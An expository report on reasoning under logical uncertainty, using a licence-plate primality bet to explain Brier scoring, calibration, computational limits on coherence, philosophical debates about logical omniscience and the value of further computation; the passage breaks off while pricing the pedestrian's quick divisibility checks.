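# Trading accuracy against computing cost when reasoning under logical uncertainty

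## Why accurate answers to mathematical questions cost computation

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth already follows from what a reasoner knows. The reasoner is uncertain because it has not done the calculation that would settle the claim, and perhaps lacks the computing resources to do it. It can still state a probability, and a longer calculation usually produces a better one. Epistemologists and computer scientists have developed two main ways of deciding how much to calculate. One weighs the benefit of each further calculation against the computing resources it would use, and stops when the next is not worthwhile. The other fixes a limit on computing resources and looks for the best estimate within it. Both require a measure of how good a probability is and how much computation it took to produce.

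Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagine two friends who see a car go by with the licence plate 7614829, and one of them offers a bet that the number is composite. Neither can test a number of that size for primality in their head. Some facts about it come almost free, though. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the whole numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For this N the logarithm is about 15.8, which gives a probability of 6.3%. The last digit shows that the number is odd. Half of all numbers are even, and no even number of this size is prime, so the odd half must hold all the primes and the probability doubles to 12.6%. The digits add up to 37, which is not a multiple of 3, so neither is the number. That removes another third of the candidates and multiplies the probability by 3/2, to 18.9%. Nor does the number end in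 0 or 5, which multiplies it by 5/4, to 23.7%. (Kosoy and Appel round the starting figure to 0.06 and arrive at 22%.)

The number 7,614,829 equals 271 × 28,099, so someone dividing it by each prime in order would find a factor at the 58th prime, 271. Each of the first 57 divisions would have raised the probability that the number is prime, to a little over 60% by the same arithmetic, and the 58th would have reduced it to zero.

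### Missing information and missing computation

If mud covered the plate's last digit, you could find out the digit by walking over to the car, but not by thinking. If the plate were clean, dividing would help and looking harder would not. *Logical Induction* (2016) calls the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical, and adds that in practice people usually face a mixture.

Logical uncertainty is common. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although the digit has one definite value and nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π. Professional mathematicians also have degrees of confidence about the open problems in their own field. Gowers (2023) reports that they are extremely confident of Goldbach's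 conjecture, quietly confident of the Riemann hypothesis, and rather less sure that large integers are hard to factorise. They seldom attach numbers to these opinions, but Gowers thinks they might give odds if pressed.

Standard probability theory cannot describe any of this. When it assigns probabilities to sentences, one of its axioms gives every logical truth probability 1 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*). Yuan shows that if the axioms of arithmetic also have probability 1, then so does every statement provable from them. A coherent assignment, meaning one that obeys the probability axioms, must give equivalent statements the same probability, and given the axioms of arithmetic, every provable statement is equivalent to a trivial truth such as "0 = 0". So "7,614,829 is composite", which a single multiplication can prove, has probability 1 even before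 anyone does the multiplication.

The same thing happens with every calculation that eventually stops. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the whole numbers, can prove what any such calculation outputs. A coherent reasoner who accepts those axioms must therefore be certain of the output before running the calculation. Bayes' rule does not help, because it changes probabilities by ruling out possibilities, and a coherent reasoner already gave zero probability to 7,614,829 being prime. On this theory, the pedestrian who divides that number by 271 learns nothing, which is absurd as a description of real people. Whether such logical omniscience is the right ideal for them is a separate question.

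Probabilities can be read as frequencies across a population of questions, but not for a single question. As Kosoy and Appel remark, a particular number is either prime or not, so the only frequency it could have is 0 or 1. They therefore score an estimator, an algorithm that takes in a question and returns a probability, on a whole population of questions. For example, about 24% of the numbers that pass the three quick checks are prime.

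This works best for questions that a computation is sure to settle. Trial division settles the bet on the licence plate within a number of steps that can be bounded in advance. Kosoy and Appel contrast this bet with the claim that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors). If that claim is true, no search will confirm it, and anyone who accepts a proof instead is trusting that its axioms are consistent. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is even harder to settle because the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. People can have opinions about such claims, but scoring an opinion requires knowing the answer, so the accounts of accuracy below fit the licence plate bet far better than they fit the continuum hypothesis.

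### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability assigned to each statement and its truth value, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. For example, assigning a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a number is prime scores 0.04 if the number is composite and 0.64 if it is prime.

Squaring the difference has a purpose. Take a batch of questions that look alike to the reasoner, suppose that a fraction q of them are true, and let the reasoner state the same probability p for each. The average score is

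q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reasoner cannot change the term q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p = q, so the best policy is to state the true frequency. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The unsquared difference is not strictly proper, because it rewards rounding probabilities to 0 or 1. With q = 0.24, a reasoner who always says 0 incurs an average difference of 0.24, while one who says 0.24 incurs 0.36.

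The two terms on the right-hand side measure different kinds of error. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) sort a forecaster's predictions into bins, one for each stated probability. Their calibration score is the average of (p − q)² over the bins, weighted by how often the forecaster used each one, where p is the stated probability and q is the fraction of the bin's questions that come out true. A forecaster is calibrated when this score is zero, meaning that 30% of the questions given 30% come out true, and likewise for every other stated probability. Their refinement score is the similarly weighted average of q(1 − q), the variance left inside the bins. The Brier score is the sum of the two.

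A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Foster and Hart suppose that it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, which gives a calibration error and a Brier score of zero, the best possible. A second says 50% every day. This forecaster is also calibrated, because it rains on half of the days (exactly half after any even number of days), but has a Brier score of 0.25. A third says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. This forecaster is badly calibrated but has found the whole pattern, and has a Brier score of only 0.0625. Calibration alone would rank the second forecaster above the third, even though the second cannot tell rainy days from dry ones.

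Always answering the base rate, as the 50% forecaster does, is the crudest way to be calibrated without insight, but there are subtler ones. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised procedure can make itself calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) therefore concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. It also notes that the split into calibration and refinement applies to logarithmic scores as well as squared errors. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) treats the refinement score as the measure of a forecaster's expertise.

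Poor calibration is also fairly easy to repair. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast lowers the Brier score, over time, by the whole of the original calibration score. This works even if an adversary chooses the weather. It requires a record of how earlier forecasts turned out. A weather forecaster gets this record by observing the weather each day, but for mathematical questions someone has to compute the past answers.

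Refinement behaves differently in mathematics and in meteorology. If a fair coin toss decided whether it rained each day, no forecaster could get a refinement score better than about 1/4. Questions that a finite calculation can decide have no such floor, because all the variance left inside the bins comes from calculation not yet done, and enough calculation removes it. Once forecasts are calibrated, more computation therefore mostly improves refinement, by sorting questions that looked alike into groups that are more nearly all true or all false.

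### What a calculation uses up

Computing an accurate answer takes time and memory. Theorists count time in elementary steps so that it doesn't depend on the hardware. Kosoy and Appel limit an estimator's time, random bits and advice. They call memory interesting but don't cover it.

Fast primality tests use random bits, which are coin tosses an algorithm uses as it runs. To check whether a number N is prime, the Miller–Rabin test picks a random number smaller than N and checks an arithmetical condition that holds whenever N is prime. An odd composite N passes one round with probability at most 1/4 and two independent rounds with probability at most 1/16, so a more reliable answer requires more random bits and more time.

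Advice is a string that the algorithm receives in advance, and it may depend on the size of the question but not on the question itself. A program for seven-digit numbers might come with a table of primes, for instance. Kosoy and Appel suggest thinking of advice as the result of a long calculation, perhaps a hopelessly slow one, done beforehand so that the program can answer quickly when the question arrives. They admit that this interpretation works only when the advice is computable. The length of the advice must be limited because a long enough string makes every question trivial. Storing whether each seven-digit number is prime takes nine million bits, about a megabyte. The same table for fourteen-digit numbers takes eleven terabytes.

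Estimators need a limit on how fast their running time may grow, and the usual limit is polynomial time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard definition, which is that a machine solves the problem in a number of steps proportional to a polynomial function of the size of the input. The running time therefore stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input's length.

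The length of a number is its count of digits, not its value. Trial division looks quick on the plate because the number has a small factor. If the number had been prime, the pedestrian would have had to try all 402 primes up to its square root, about 2,760. For fourteen-digit numbers, the count can reach 664,579. In general, trial division may have to search up to the square root of the number, which is about 10^(n/2) for an n-digit number and grows faster than any fixed power of n. Doubling the number of digits multiplies the running time of an n³-step algorithm by eight, but it roughly squares the running time of trial division.

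A reasoner's uncertainty about a mathematical question depends on both the question and the computing resources available. Primality is a slightly misleading example because in 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a method that decides it exactly in polynomial time, without random bits. A person doing mental arithmetic may be unsure whether 7,614,829 is prime, but a reasoner with polynomial time need never be unsure, in the long run, whether a number is prime. By contrast, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding whether the smallest prime factor of a large number ends in 1.

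### Why accuracy is an average over questions

A program that ignores its input and prints "composite" is right about 7,614,829 and uses as little computation as a program can. For any other single yes-or-no question, some equally simple program is right, since one of the two constant answers must be correct. The amount of computation needed to answer one question therefore means very little. It is meaningful for a method of answering many questions when one does not know which of them will come up.

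The table below lists the pedestrian's quick checks. A single case like the licence plate can be very misleading, so the last column gives the average Brier score over all numbers about the size of the one on the plate, for someone who states the probability shown when a number passes and 0 when it fails.

| Checks passed so far | Share of numbers passing | Stated probability of "prime" | Squared error on 7,614,829 | Average Brier score |
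|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.3% | 0.004 | 0.059 |
| Odd | 1/2 | 12.6% | 0.016 | 0.055 |
| Also not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 18.9% | 0.036 | 0.051 |
| Also not a multiple of 5 | 4/15 | 23.7% | 0.056 | 0.048 |

For the number on this plate, every check made the estimate worse, and the squared error ended at fourteen times its starting value. Averaged over numbers of that size, the same checks reduced the error by nearly a fifth. The pedestrian made no mistake. The number was one of the many composites that pass all three checks, and no one can know that without further calculation.

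To define an average error, Kosoy and Appel attach a probability distribution to every problem, which states how likely each question is to come up. Because polynomial time describes how running time grows with the size of the question, they use a family of distributions, one for each size, and judge an estimator by its average error as the size increases. Each size must include a variety of questions, because if all the questions of a given size had the same answer, a single bit of advice per size would give the estimator every answer without any calculation.

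Whether a reasoner is calibrated depends on the distribution of questions. For example, 60% of the odd numbers from 1 to 30 are prime, so a reasoner who gives every odd number a 60% chance of being prime is calibrated on that range. The same reasoner would be badly miscalibrated on seven-digit numbers, where only about 13% of the odd ones are prime.

### An exact curve for the numbers 1 to 30

The accuracy–cost curve of a problem gives the lowest average error reachable at each level of computing cost. We usually can't draw this curve for large problems, but we can find it for a tiny one by counting. Let x be a whole number from 1 to 30, with each equally likely, and suppose the question is whether x is prime. Ten of the thirty numbers are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29). The cost is the number of remainders the reasoner computes. The reasoner can divide only by 2, 3 or 5 and,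 for now, must choose the divisors before seeing x. It is given the relevant frequencies as advice, so it doesn't have to compute them.

With no division at all the best answer is the base rate, 1/3, and the Brier score is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222.

With one division, the reasoner does best to divide by 2. Nine of the fifteen odd numbers are prime, a frequency of 3/5, and one of the fifteen even numbers is prime, a frequency of 1/15. Stating these two frequencies gives an average of 3/5 × 2/5 and 1/15 × 14/15, or 0.151. Dividing by 3 instead would give 0.180, and dividing by 5 would give 0.200.

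With two divisions the best pair is 2 and 3, which together determine the remainder on division by 6:

| x divided by 6 leaves | Numbers in the class | Primes among them | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 7, 13, 19, 25 | 7, 13, 19 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 2, 8, 14, 20, 26 | 2 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | 3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 10, 16, 22, 28 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 | all five | 1 |

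Three of the six classes are already settled, so they contribute nothing to the Brier score. The other three contribute 0.24, 0.16 and 0.16, and dividing their sum by six gives a score of 0.093. If we also know the remainder on division by 5, we can determine x, and the score falls to zero.

The scores on the curve are 0.222, 0.151, 0.093 and 0. All four estimators are perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement is refinement. The first division lowers the score by 0.071, the second by 0.058 and the third by 0.093. The gains therefore don't shrink steadily, and a reasoner who stopped because the second division helped less than the first would miss the largest gain.

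To compile those frequencies, somebody had to find out which of the thirty numbers are prime, and could have stored the thirty answers instead. The frequencies save hardly anything at this size. They are more useful for larger numbers, where a few fractions still describe the classes but a full table of answers grows tenfold with every digit.

Kosoy and Appel introduce their theory with a model of this form. Someone draws x at random and tells the reasoner only m(x), a partial description of x such as its remainder when divided by 6. The reasoner's best estimate is the average answer over all the x that fit the description, and no other function of m(x) has a smaller mean squared error. The reasoner in this model lacks information about x, whereas a real estimator is given x in full and is limited only in how much computation it can do.

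The difference shows up even among thirty numbers. If the reasoner can choose the second divisor after seeing the first remainder, the best plan is to divide by 5 first, although 5 is the least informative of the three divisors when used alone, and then by 2 or 3 depending on the result. When 5 leaves remainder 3, for example, the candidates are 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 and 28, and parity settles every one of them. This plan scores 0.072 with two divisions, against 0.093 for the remainder on division by 6. The lowest point on the curve at a given cost therefore depends on every procedure the budget allows, not on the frequencies within one fixed set of classes. With three divisors, one can check all the plans by hand. For programs in general, as Kosoy and Appel note, showing that a particular estimator is the best means proving that no other polynomial-time estimator can outperform it, and such proofs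 are likely to be difficult.

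## Whether a cheaper, less accurate belief can be rational

A pedestrian who makes the three quick checks and stops there gives the number on the plate a 23.7% chance of being prime. By the standard theory the only coherent figure is zero. Philosophers disagree about whether the pedestrian has fallen short of rationality, and the disagreement comes from four claims that look plausible one at a time but cannot all be true:

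1. Rationality requires everyone's degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms.
2. Anyone who obeys the axioms is certain of every logical truth.
3. No human being can manage that.
4. Rationality never requires what a person cannot do.

The plate is an example because "if the basic axioms of arithmetic hold, then 7,614,829 is composite" is itself a logical truth.

### An ideal out of reach

David Christensen, in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), rejects the claim that rationality never requires the impossible. His book is mostly about where logic constrains belief. A careful historian may believe each of the 300 sentences in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake, which is sensible even though these beliefs contradict one another. The conflict disappears if she instead holds each belief to a degree. If each sentence has a 99% chance of being right and the errors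 are independent, the chance that all 300 are right is about 5%. Christensen therefore applies logic to degrees of belief, through the probability axioms, and accepts that no human meets the standard they set. Limited time and brainpower excuse people for missing that standard but do not lower it.

This standard is less harsh than it sounds, because we already call some beliefs and choices mistaken when people could not have done better. A paranoid delusion is irrational even if the person cannot shake it off, and a chess move can be a blunder even if no human player could have seen why. Declan Smithies, in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), adds that everyone has justification for certainty in every logical truth, whether or not they can make use of it. It is also hard to say why a person must be certain of a proof with three steps but not one with thirty, unless the requirement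 depends on how clever that person is.

But nobody calls the chess player irrational for missing a refutation forty moves deep. We grade the move and the player separately, and Christensen's opponents care about the player. Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), holds that a theory of rationality has to fit creatures with finite brains and finite time. To count as having beliefs at all, a person must draw some of the sound inferences that would be useful, though not every one. Cherniak illustrates the limits with an imaginary computer that looks for contradictions among beliefs by truth table, taking no longer over each line than light takes to cross a proton. Given 138 logically independent beliefs and twenty billion years, it would not finish. (The table has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41.)

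Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) makes a different objection, that rules about which statements follow from which are not yet advice about what to believe. Someone who notices that their beliefs imply something absurd should often drop one of the beliefs instead of accepting the consequence. Under Harman's principle of clutter avoidance, people also should not fill their minds with trivial consequences, such as every disjunction that follows from "it is raining", because doing so wastes limited memory and attention.

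Christensen has a fairly good reply to the objection about clutter. A person can be coherent without having an opinion about everything, as long as the opinions they do have could form part of some complete probability assignment. Cherniak's point is harder to answer this way, because even a modest collection of opinions may be too large to check for coherence.

Julia Staffel takes a middle position in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). She keeps coherence as the ideal and measures how far people are from it. Measuring this distance is useful only if getting closer is beneficial even for people who never reach the ideal, and Staffel argues that it is. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.3 to a number being prime and 0.9 to it being composite, although exactly one must be true. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.2 and 0.8. Moving to that pair reduces the sum of the two squared errors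 from 0.10 to 0.08 if the number is composite, and from 1.30 to 1.28 if it is prime. The sum falls by 0.02 in either case, and by 0.015 if the person moves only halfway, to 0.25 and 0.85.

Whether becoming more coherent makes a person more accurate depends on which way their probabilities move. Someone who moved from 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.5 would also have probabilities that add up to 1, but their squared error on the composite plate would rise from 0.10 to 0.50.

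Staffel's approach treats full coherence as the ideal and grades people by their distance from it. If a calculation can settle a claim, the only coherent probability for that claim is its truth value, as with the plate. The squared distance between a person's probability and the coherent one is then the squared error on that question, and its average over many such questions is the Brier score. Grading people by this distance therefore ranks estimators of arithmetical facts just as a Brier score does. However, nobody can use the distance as a guide on a single question, since measuring it requires the answer.

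### What coherence costs

Harman noticed that storing probabilities takes a lot of memory. To be ready to revise a single opinion in response to any combination of ten pieces of evidence, a person would have to store a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Twenty pieces of evidence would require about a million probabilities, and thirty would require about a billion.

One way to save space is to store only a few probabilities and make sure they are consistent with each other. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied how hard it is to check this. They open with an example in which A has probability 0.8, B has probability 0.3, and the question is whether a compound of the two can have probability 0.6. "A and B" cannot, because its probability is at most 0.3, and "A or B" cannot, because its probability is at least 0.8. "If A then B",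 read as "not A, or B", cannot either, because its probability is at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

In general, n basic statements can be true or false in 2^n combinations. A set of probabilities for compound statements is consistent if some way of spreading a total probability of 1 over those combinations yields every probability in the set. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that deciding consistency is NP-complete when the compounds are clauses, which have the form "this or that or the other", with each part a basic statement or its negation. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. Here the certificate is a list of combinations, and they show that m + 1 combinations are always enough for m clauses. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and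 essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that none exists, as Aaronson reports in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

If every probability is 1, the question is whether all the clauses can be true together. This is satisfiability, which is NP-complete, so it is unsurprising that the general problem is hard. But adding probabilities can also make an easy problem hard. When each clause has at most two parts, ordinary satisfiability can be solved in polynomial time, yet Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that the version with probabilities is still NP-complete.

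A timetable shows how their proof works. Suppose a school has to fit its exams into three time slots, and two exams with a student in common cannot share a slot. For each exam, the statements "it is in slot 1", "it is in slot 2" and "it is in slot 3" each get probability 1/3. Every clause ruling out a clash, such as "the chemistry exam is not in slot 1 or the French exam is not in slot 1", gets probability 1, and so does every clause ruling out two slots for the same exam. Without the thirds, leaving every exam out of every slot would satisfy all these clauses. With them, the three probabilities for an exam add up to 1, and no exam can be in two slots, so every combination with positive probability puts each exam in exactly one slot. Each such combination is a workable timetable. Conversely, if there is a workable timetable, rotating its slots gives two more, and giving each of the three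 timetables probability 1/3 produces all the thirds. The probabilities are therefore consistent exactly when the exams fit, and deciding whether they fit is NP-complete.

This result concerns how computing time grows in the worst case, so it doesn't show how hard any particular person's opinions are to check. Twenty basic statements have only about a million combinations of truth values, which a computer can check quickly. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for two-part clauses whose statements are not linked in a loop. For example, if A shares a clause with B, and B shares one with C, then C cannot share one with A. They also report promising early experience with practical methods for other cases.

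Despite the theorem, coherence also takes little computation for someone willing to be wrong. A person could toss a coin for each basic statement, become certain of the results, and work out every compound statement from there. These opinions would be perfectly coherent and take almost no effort, but they would be worthless. Coherence becomes difficult when a person must also respect what they already know. If the coin-tosser had to make 500 known clauses come out true, finding suitable truth values for the basic statements would again be a satisfiability problem.

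A Bayesian network is coherent from the start, so its probabilities don't need to be checked for coherence. It consists of a diagram of variables connected by arrows and, for each variable, a table of probabilities given the variables whose arrows lead into it. If there are thirty yes-or-no variables and no more than three arrows lead into any of them, 240 numbers are enough, instead of Harman's billion. This saves memory but takes computing time, because most of the probabilities people want are not in the tables and have to be calculated from them.

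Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities exactly in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A network can encode a satisfiability problem by using a fair coin flip for the truth of each basic statement, and further variables for whether each clause is true and whether all the clauses are true. The probability that all the clauses are true is above zero exactly when the problem has a solution, so anyone who could compute such probabilities exactly could solve satisfiability.

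Approximating the probability for that network takes little computation. Tossing all the coins 10,000 times and counting how often every clause comes out true will usually give the probability to within 0.01. This won't distinguish zero from one in a trillion, but for many purposes that doesn't matter. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is hard once there is evidence to take into account. Unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time (P = NP), no polynomial-time method can guarantee an error below 1/2 for every network and every piece of evidence. Always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so this result leaves no room for a useful guarantee.

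Evidence can make even a rough estimate hard to compute. Suppose we add a coin Z to the network and learn that one of two things happened. Either Z came up heads and the other coins satisfied every clause, or Z, the other coins and ten extra coins all came up tails. If the clauses have no solution, Z must have been tails. If they have at least one, the probability of heads is at least 1,024/1,025, because the alternative needed ten more coins to come up tails. A rough estimate of that probability would therefore show whether a solution exists. Sampling doesn't help, because with a hundred coins and few solutions, the samples would almost never match the evidence.

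The networks in these hardness arguments contain tables full of zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that a sampling method gives reliable approximations in reasonable time when no probability in the tables is too extreme and there are only a few observations. Networks without loops are easy to solve exactly. Many ordinary networks are of these kinds, so the hardness theorems do not apply to them.

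Christensen can accept all these theorems, since he never claimed that people could be coherent. They are a bigger problem for the suggestion that people should get as close to the ideal as they can, because the 1993 theorem means that even a guaranteed rough approximation can be infeasible to compute. A limited reasoner will do well on some questions and badly on others, and may not know which.

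### Coherence relative to what one has worked out

Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the theory of personal probability, raised the problem of cost in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must work out the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. If the prize is one dollar, a guess is worth ten cents and knowing the digit is worth a dollar, so it is foolish to spend more than ninety cents on calculating. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

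The standard theory cannot represent the choice between calculating a digit and settling for a less accurate belief about it, because a coherent person already gives the correct digit probability 1 and so gains nothing from the calculation. I. J. Good proposed taking the time and effort of thinking into account when maximising expected utility, which he called Type II rationality. But this requires probabilities that people can hold before they have done the thinking.

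Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, published in the same year as Savage's article, replaced logical possibility with personal possibility. Something is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false, and people do not automatically know everything that follows from what they know. The axioms keep their form, but people need not give a statement probability 1 unless they know it is true, or add the probabilities of alternatives unless they know that the alternatives exclude each other. Until the pedestrian tries dividing 7,614,829 by 271, it is personally possible that the number is prime, and giving that a probability of 23.7% breaks no rule.

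The usual argument for the axioms also supports this change. It relies on a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to a person but together lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives 0.3 to "prime" and 0.9 to "composite" will pay 30 cents and 90 cents for two bets, exactly one of which pays a dollar. They are certain to lose 20 cents and could have known this without doing any division. The pedestrian who pays 23 cents for a dollar bet on "prime" is also certain to lose, in that arithmetic rules out winning. But a bookmaker can exploit this reliably only by knowing the factor, which is like taking bets on a race after seeing the finish. If a sure loss has to be a loss in every case the bettor considers possible, the argument counts against the first person but not the pedestrian.

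The argument from accuracy changes in the same way. In its standard version, an incoherent person could have had probabilities closer to the truth in every possible case. For the number on the plate, a probability of 0 that it is prime is more accurate than 23.7%. But the pedestrian cannot yet rule out that the number is prime, and in that case 0 would be much less accurate.

Hacking's version also allows people to learn from calculation. When the pedestrian finds that 271 divides the number, the possibility that it is prime disappears and the probability falls to zero by Bayes' rule, just as it would after an observation. In 1915, for example, Einstein learned by calculation that general relativity accounts for the drift of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), built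 on Hacking's idea to explain how such a discovery could support the theory.

I think the main weakness of Hacking's proposal is that it asks too little.

If rationality only requires people to respect the logical implications they have noticed, then someone who has never noticed that "A and B" implies A may give the conjunction a higher probability than A. People who reason less therefore have fewer rules to obey. This standard also doesn't determine which of the permitted probabilities is better. Before someone tests a number by division, a 90% probability that it is prime is as acceptable as 6.3%, although anyone who used 90% for numbers of that size would score terribly on accuracy.

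Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) makes the limits more explicit by requiring coherence only over a limited set of sentences and a limited stock of inferences. For the plate, the sentences might be "the number is odd", "3 divides it", "5 divides it" and "it is prime", and the inference might be that a large number with a small divisor is composite. The pedestrian has to be coherent about those. If somebody mentions 271, the set grows and the probabilities may have to change. Gaifman accepts that a person's probabilities shift with context in this way.

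A person who has included both a sentence and an inference can no longer use the excuse that they never put the two together, which rules out some of the laziness that Hacking permits. But restricting the sentences does not by itself make coherence easy to check, because checking a limited set against the whole of propositional logic is still the NP-complete problem above, with the size of the set as the size of the problem. Keeping the set small or the inferences few reduces the computation, but Gaifman's framework leaves open how small or how few they should be.

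### Whether cost is a reason for a belief

Suppose the pedestrian stops at 23.7% because more division would be tedious. It is natural to call this a practical reason, like a reason to go home early. The price of electricity has no bearing on whether 7,614,829 is prime, and a bribe for believing that it is prime would not be evidence. Two people who have done the same three checks should surely state the same probability, even if one of them is in a hurry. On this view, the effort and expense of calculating bear on whether to continue, but the probability should depend only on the evidence and the results so far.

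The opposing argument is that even someone who cares only about accuracy has to ration computation, because a step used on one question is not available for another. Suppose two numbers are drawn independently from 1 to 30, and three divisions are allowed across both, with the divisors fixed in advance as before. Using all three on one number settles it and leaves the other at the base rate of 1/3, for an average Brier score of 0.111. Using two on one number and one on the other gives a worse score of 0.122. The most accurate policy therefore leaves one number entirely unexamined. Money and boredom play no part in this choice, so it is hard to call the reason for it merely practical.

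Defenders of the practical view can answer that this is still a reason for dividing one number and not the other. The probability of 1/3 is justified because ten of the thirty numbers are prime, and the limited number of divisions doesn't make it any more or less correct. This seems right about the probability itself. But anyone who gives this answer concedes that accuracy alone can be a reason to stop calculating, and that a person who stops for that reason has made no epistemic mistake. The two sides then differ mainly over whether the rules for conducting an inquiry belong to epistemology.

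Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) defends the study of ideal rationality and argues that norms tailored to human limits depend too much on convention. The pedestrian illustrates the worry, since their limits depend on whether they are tired and whether they have a pencil. David Thorstad replies in *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?* (2024), drawing on theories of bounded rationality from cognitive science and trying to find a place for ideals within them. Stating the limit explicitly removes part of Carr's difficulty. Whether 1/3 is the best probability for someone who can do no divisions, or for someone who can do two, is then a mathematical question with a definite answer. The choice of limit still needs a separate defence.

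## Weighing each further calculation against its price

A reasoner with no fixed limit on computation can decide when to stop by assigning each further calculation a penalty, measured in money, time or accuracy lost on other questions.

The statistician I. J. Good was an early advocate of taking the time and effort of calculation into account. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) quotes his 1952 remark that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred". His Type II rationality requires probabilities that can change through thought alone, which he called dynamic probabilities and applied to chess. Both players see the whole board, and with perfect play the position is already won, drawn or lost. Yet a player who gives White a 60% chance of winning may raise this to 90% after ten minutes of analysis, without observing anything new. Under Type II rationality,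 those ten minutes count against doing the analysis, so the player may be right to keep an opinion that more analysis would have changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes how Good later fit such changes into ordinary probability theory. His method is to imagine an accomplice who knows whether the number on the licence plate is prime but reveals only a little at a time. Arithmetic settles whether the number is prime, but a coherent person can still be uncertain about what the accomplice will say next. The encyclopedia calls this a trick that changes the subject of the uncertainty, which is fair because the pedestrian was not offered a bet about an accomplice. The trick is still useful because it lets us treat doing a division like getting a hint from another person, and by the 1960s decision theorists knew how to calculate the value of a hint.

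The value of a piece of information is how much it improves a decision, averaged over what the information might turn out to be. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) credit Matheson with extending this idea to calculations in 1968, and Good with independently proposing it for chess the same year. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into a theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, and used the theory to control search in an Othello-playing program.

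Let M be the expected payoff of the best action available, given the results so far. The net value of a calculation c is then

N(c) = E[M when the reasoner finally stops] − M now − E[total cost from c onwards],

where E stands for an average over the possible results, and the reasoner does c first and continues in the best way afterwards. The reasoner chooses the calculation with the highest N and stops when no N is positive. Russell and Wefald's term "value of computation" refers to N, with the cost already subtracted. It is easier to compare value with price if the two stay separate, so "value" here means only the improvement in M.

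Finding the best way to continue can be difficult, so Russell and Wefald also used a one-step version, which assumes the reasoner will stop right after c. The value of c is then E[M after c] − M now, and the reasoner does c if this exceeds the price of c alone.

In the one-step version, a calculation has value only if one of its possible results would change the decision. Its value cannot be negative if the reasoner's current probability equals the average of the probabilities the calculation might lead to. The pedestrian example meets this condition, because half of 12.6% plus half of zero is 6.3%, the current probability.

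### Pricing the checks on the licence plate

The friend in Kosoy and Appel's example offers odds of 10 to 1, so the pedestrian stakes 1 to win 10 if the number is prime. The friend is only guessing, so the offer is no evidence about the number. The pedestrian does the three quick checks, accepts the bet and loses.

Kosoy and Appel put no price on the checks. This report adds one, measured in stakes, in the calculation below. The calculation covers all numbers of about this size and starts before the pedestrian has looked at any digits. It treats divisibility by different primes as independent.

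If q is the probability that the number is prime, the bet is worth 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1 stakes, which is positive when q is above 1/11, or 9.1%. The starting probability is 6.3%, so without any checks the pedestrian should decline the bet and get nothing.

If the number is odd, the probability that it is prime rises to 12.6% and the bet is worth 0.388 stakes. If it is even, the pedestrian declines. Half of all numbers are odd, so the parity check is worth half of 0.388, or 0.194 stakes. Dividing by 3 first would be worth only 0.027, because a number that isn't divisible by 3 has a 9.5% chance of being prime, barely enough to bet on. Dividing by 5 first would be worth nothing on the one-step version, because the probability would be only 7.9% even if the number weren't divisible by 5, and the pedestrian would decline either way.

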